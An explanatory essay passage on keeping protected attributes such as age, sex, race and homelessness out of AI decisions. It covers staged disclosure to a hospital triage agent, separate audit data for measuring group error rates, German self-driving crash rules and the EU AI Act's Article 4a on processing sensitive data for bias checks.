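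In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them the background. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. A single case can't show how often background information changes a conclusion, and differences between laboratories may explain some of the disagreement. The study withheld the background completely, so it didn't test revealing it later.

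A hospital could use the same idea with an AI agent. The agent first rates a patient's urgency from symptoms and vital signs, and the software saves the rating before revealing the patient's age and sex. The agent can then revise the rating or order a pregnancy test. Finally, when the agent plans where the patient will recover, the software reveals whether the patient is homeless. Telling a model to forget what it has read is just another instruction to ignore something, so the first stage has to run before the model reads the full record.

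This gives the hospital a record of which fact changed which decision, and engineers can look for patterns across thousands of patients. The agent may still respond wrongly when it learns that someone is homeless, and its written reasons may not show why it changed its decision. It may also stick too closely to its first rating when a relevant fact is revealed later. Working in stages takes too long for a vehicle that must brake within a fraction of a second.

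### Checking for bias without the data

Removing a protected attribute from an agent's inputs can remove the evidence that the agent treats groups differently. Suppose a vehicle's camera software encounters 9,000 adults and 1,000 children, and fails to detect 135 of the adults (1.5%) and 65 of the children (6.5%), or 2% of people overall. Without data on age, engineers see only the 2% and can't tell that the software is more than four times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

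A pedestrian whom the software missed doesn't appear in the vehicle's own records, so somebody has to find the pedestrians independently, for example by marking them in the images by hand, and estimate who is a child. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues added such labels to thousands of street images before testing eight pedestrian detectors, which missed children more often than adults. The sample also has to include enough children. If it had only 20, software with a 6.5% miss rate would have about a one in four chance of detecting all of them.

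Some checks don't need data about real people. All three hiring studies changed names or pronouns on otherwise identical CVs, so the researchers already knew each fictitious applicant's sex. Such tests show whether an agent responds to a particular signal, but not whether its predictions are less accurate for one group of real people. For example, they wouldn't reveal that the American heart-risk formula would be less accurate for black patients if doctors removed race from it.

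For that, an organisation can keep audit data separate from decision data:

1. The agent receives only the permitted inputs and records each decision under a case number.
2. A separate team stores protected attributes under the same case numbers, where neither the agent nor its users can see them.
3. After the decisions, and once the outcomes are known, the team links the two sets of records and calculates error rates for each group.
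4. Engineers receive the group rates but no individual's attributes.

This arrangement also has weaknesses. If only one applicant in a department is disabled, a report on disabled applicants reveals what happened to that person, so the team has to merge or leave out very small groups. People who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer. Engineers who repeatedly adjust an agent until it passes the audit may fit it to the people in the sample without removing the bias.

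Correcting the agent may also require the attribute during training. For example, engineers can train a model with gender and then score everyone as if they had the same gender. The agent then doesn't need an applicant's gender to make a decision, but the engineers need the gender of past applicants to train the model.

### Laws on collection, use and bias checks

Under the principle of data minimisation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations may collect and process personal data only if it is adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. An observation that could never change a decision is hard to justify as necessary for that decision. But an observation with a small positive value isn't automatically necessary either, and the law doesn't define necessity by expected utility. Data that an agent doesn't need for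 its decisions may still be necessary for another purpose, such as an audit.

The GDPR allows organisations to process "special categories" of data only under specific exceptions. According to the glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company checking whether its software misses children or favours women faces fewer legal obstacles than one checking for racial bias.

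Germany's rules for self-driving cars instead limit how the cars use information. In nonbinding guidelines from 2017, a government-appointed ethics commission recommended that cars in unavoidable accidents not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also opposed offsetting victims against one another, though it accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

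In 2021 the German parliament added rules on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended in November 2023, requires these vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal features. The framework remains in use, and an Act of May 2026 amended the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on approving and operating these vehicles.

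The statute doesn't forbid a car from detecting children, so a car can slow down near them in case they run into the road, as long as its software for unavoidable crashes doesn't weight their lives differently. It is less clear whether that software may use age to predict injury. A car that valued every life equally and minimised expected deaths would tend to steer away from an old person, who is more likely to die from the same impact. The commission's ban on any distinction by age seems to forbid this, but the statute mentions only weighting and doesn't define personal features.

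It is difficult to check whether a car obeys this rule. After an accident or unplanned swerve, the statute requires the vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed and acceleration. None of the 13 describes the people outside the vehicle. An investigator could learn that a car swerved, but not whether it swerved because of a pedestrian's age. Regulators would have to test the software on simulated pedestrians who differ only in age, much as the hiring researchers changed only the name.

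The EU has a similar rule for approving fully automated vehicles. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) bars discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. The regulation remains in force in a version consolidated in March 2026.

The EU's AI Act addresses the audit problem by permitting organisations to process special categories of data for bias checks. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, the developers of AI for uses such as hiring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with Article 4a, which also covers developers of other AI systems and models, as well as "deployers", the organisations that use AI.

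Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July. The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing whenever it was "necessary", but lawmakers restored the requirement that it be "strictly necessary". In January, EU data protection authorities had recommended keeping the stricter test, according to the National Law Review.

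The conditions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* resemble those of keeping audit data in a separate store. An organisation has to restrict and document access, limit re-use, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. A company that wanted only to repeat the name-swapping experiments would probably fail that condition, because fictitious applicants are enough. A company investigating whether its software predicts job performance less accurately for one ethnic group would have a stronger case.

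Two of the safeguards could make audits harder. The organisation must not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it, and read literally, this rule makes it difficult to bring in an independent auditor. The organisation must also delete the data, so it may have to collect it again to check whether a later version of the agent has the same bias.

Article 4a states that it does not oblige deployers, or developers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, as Gerszberg and colleagues note.
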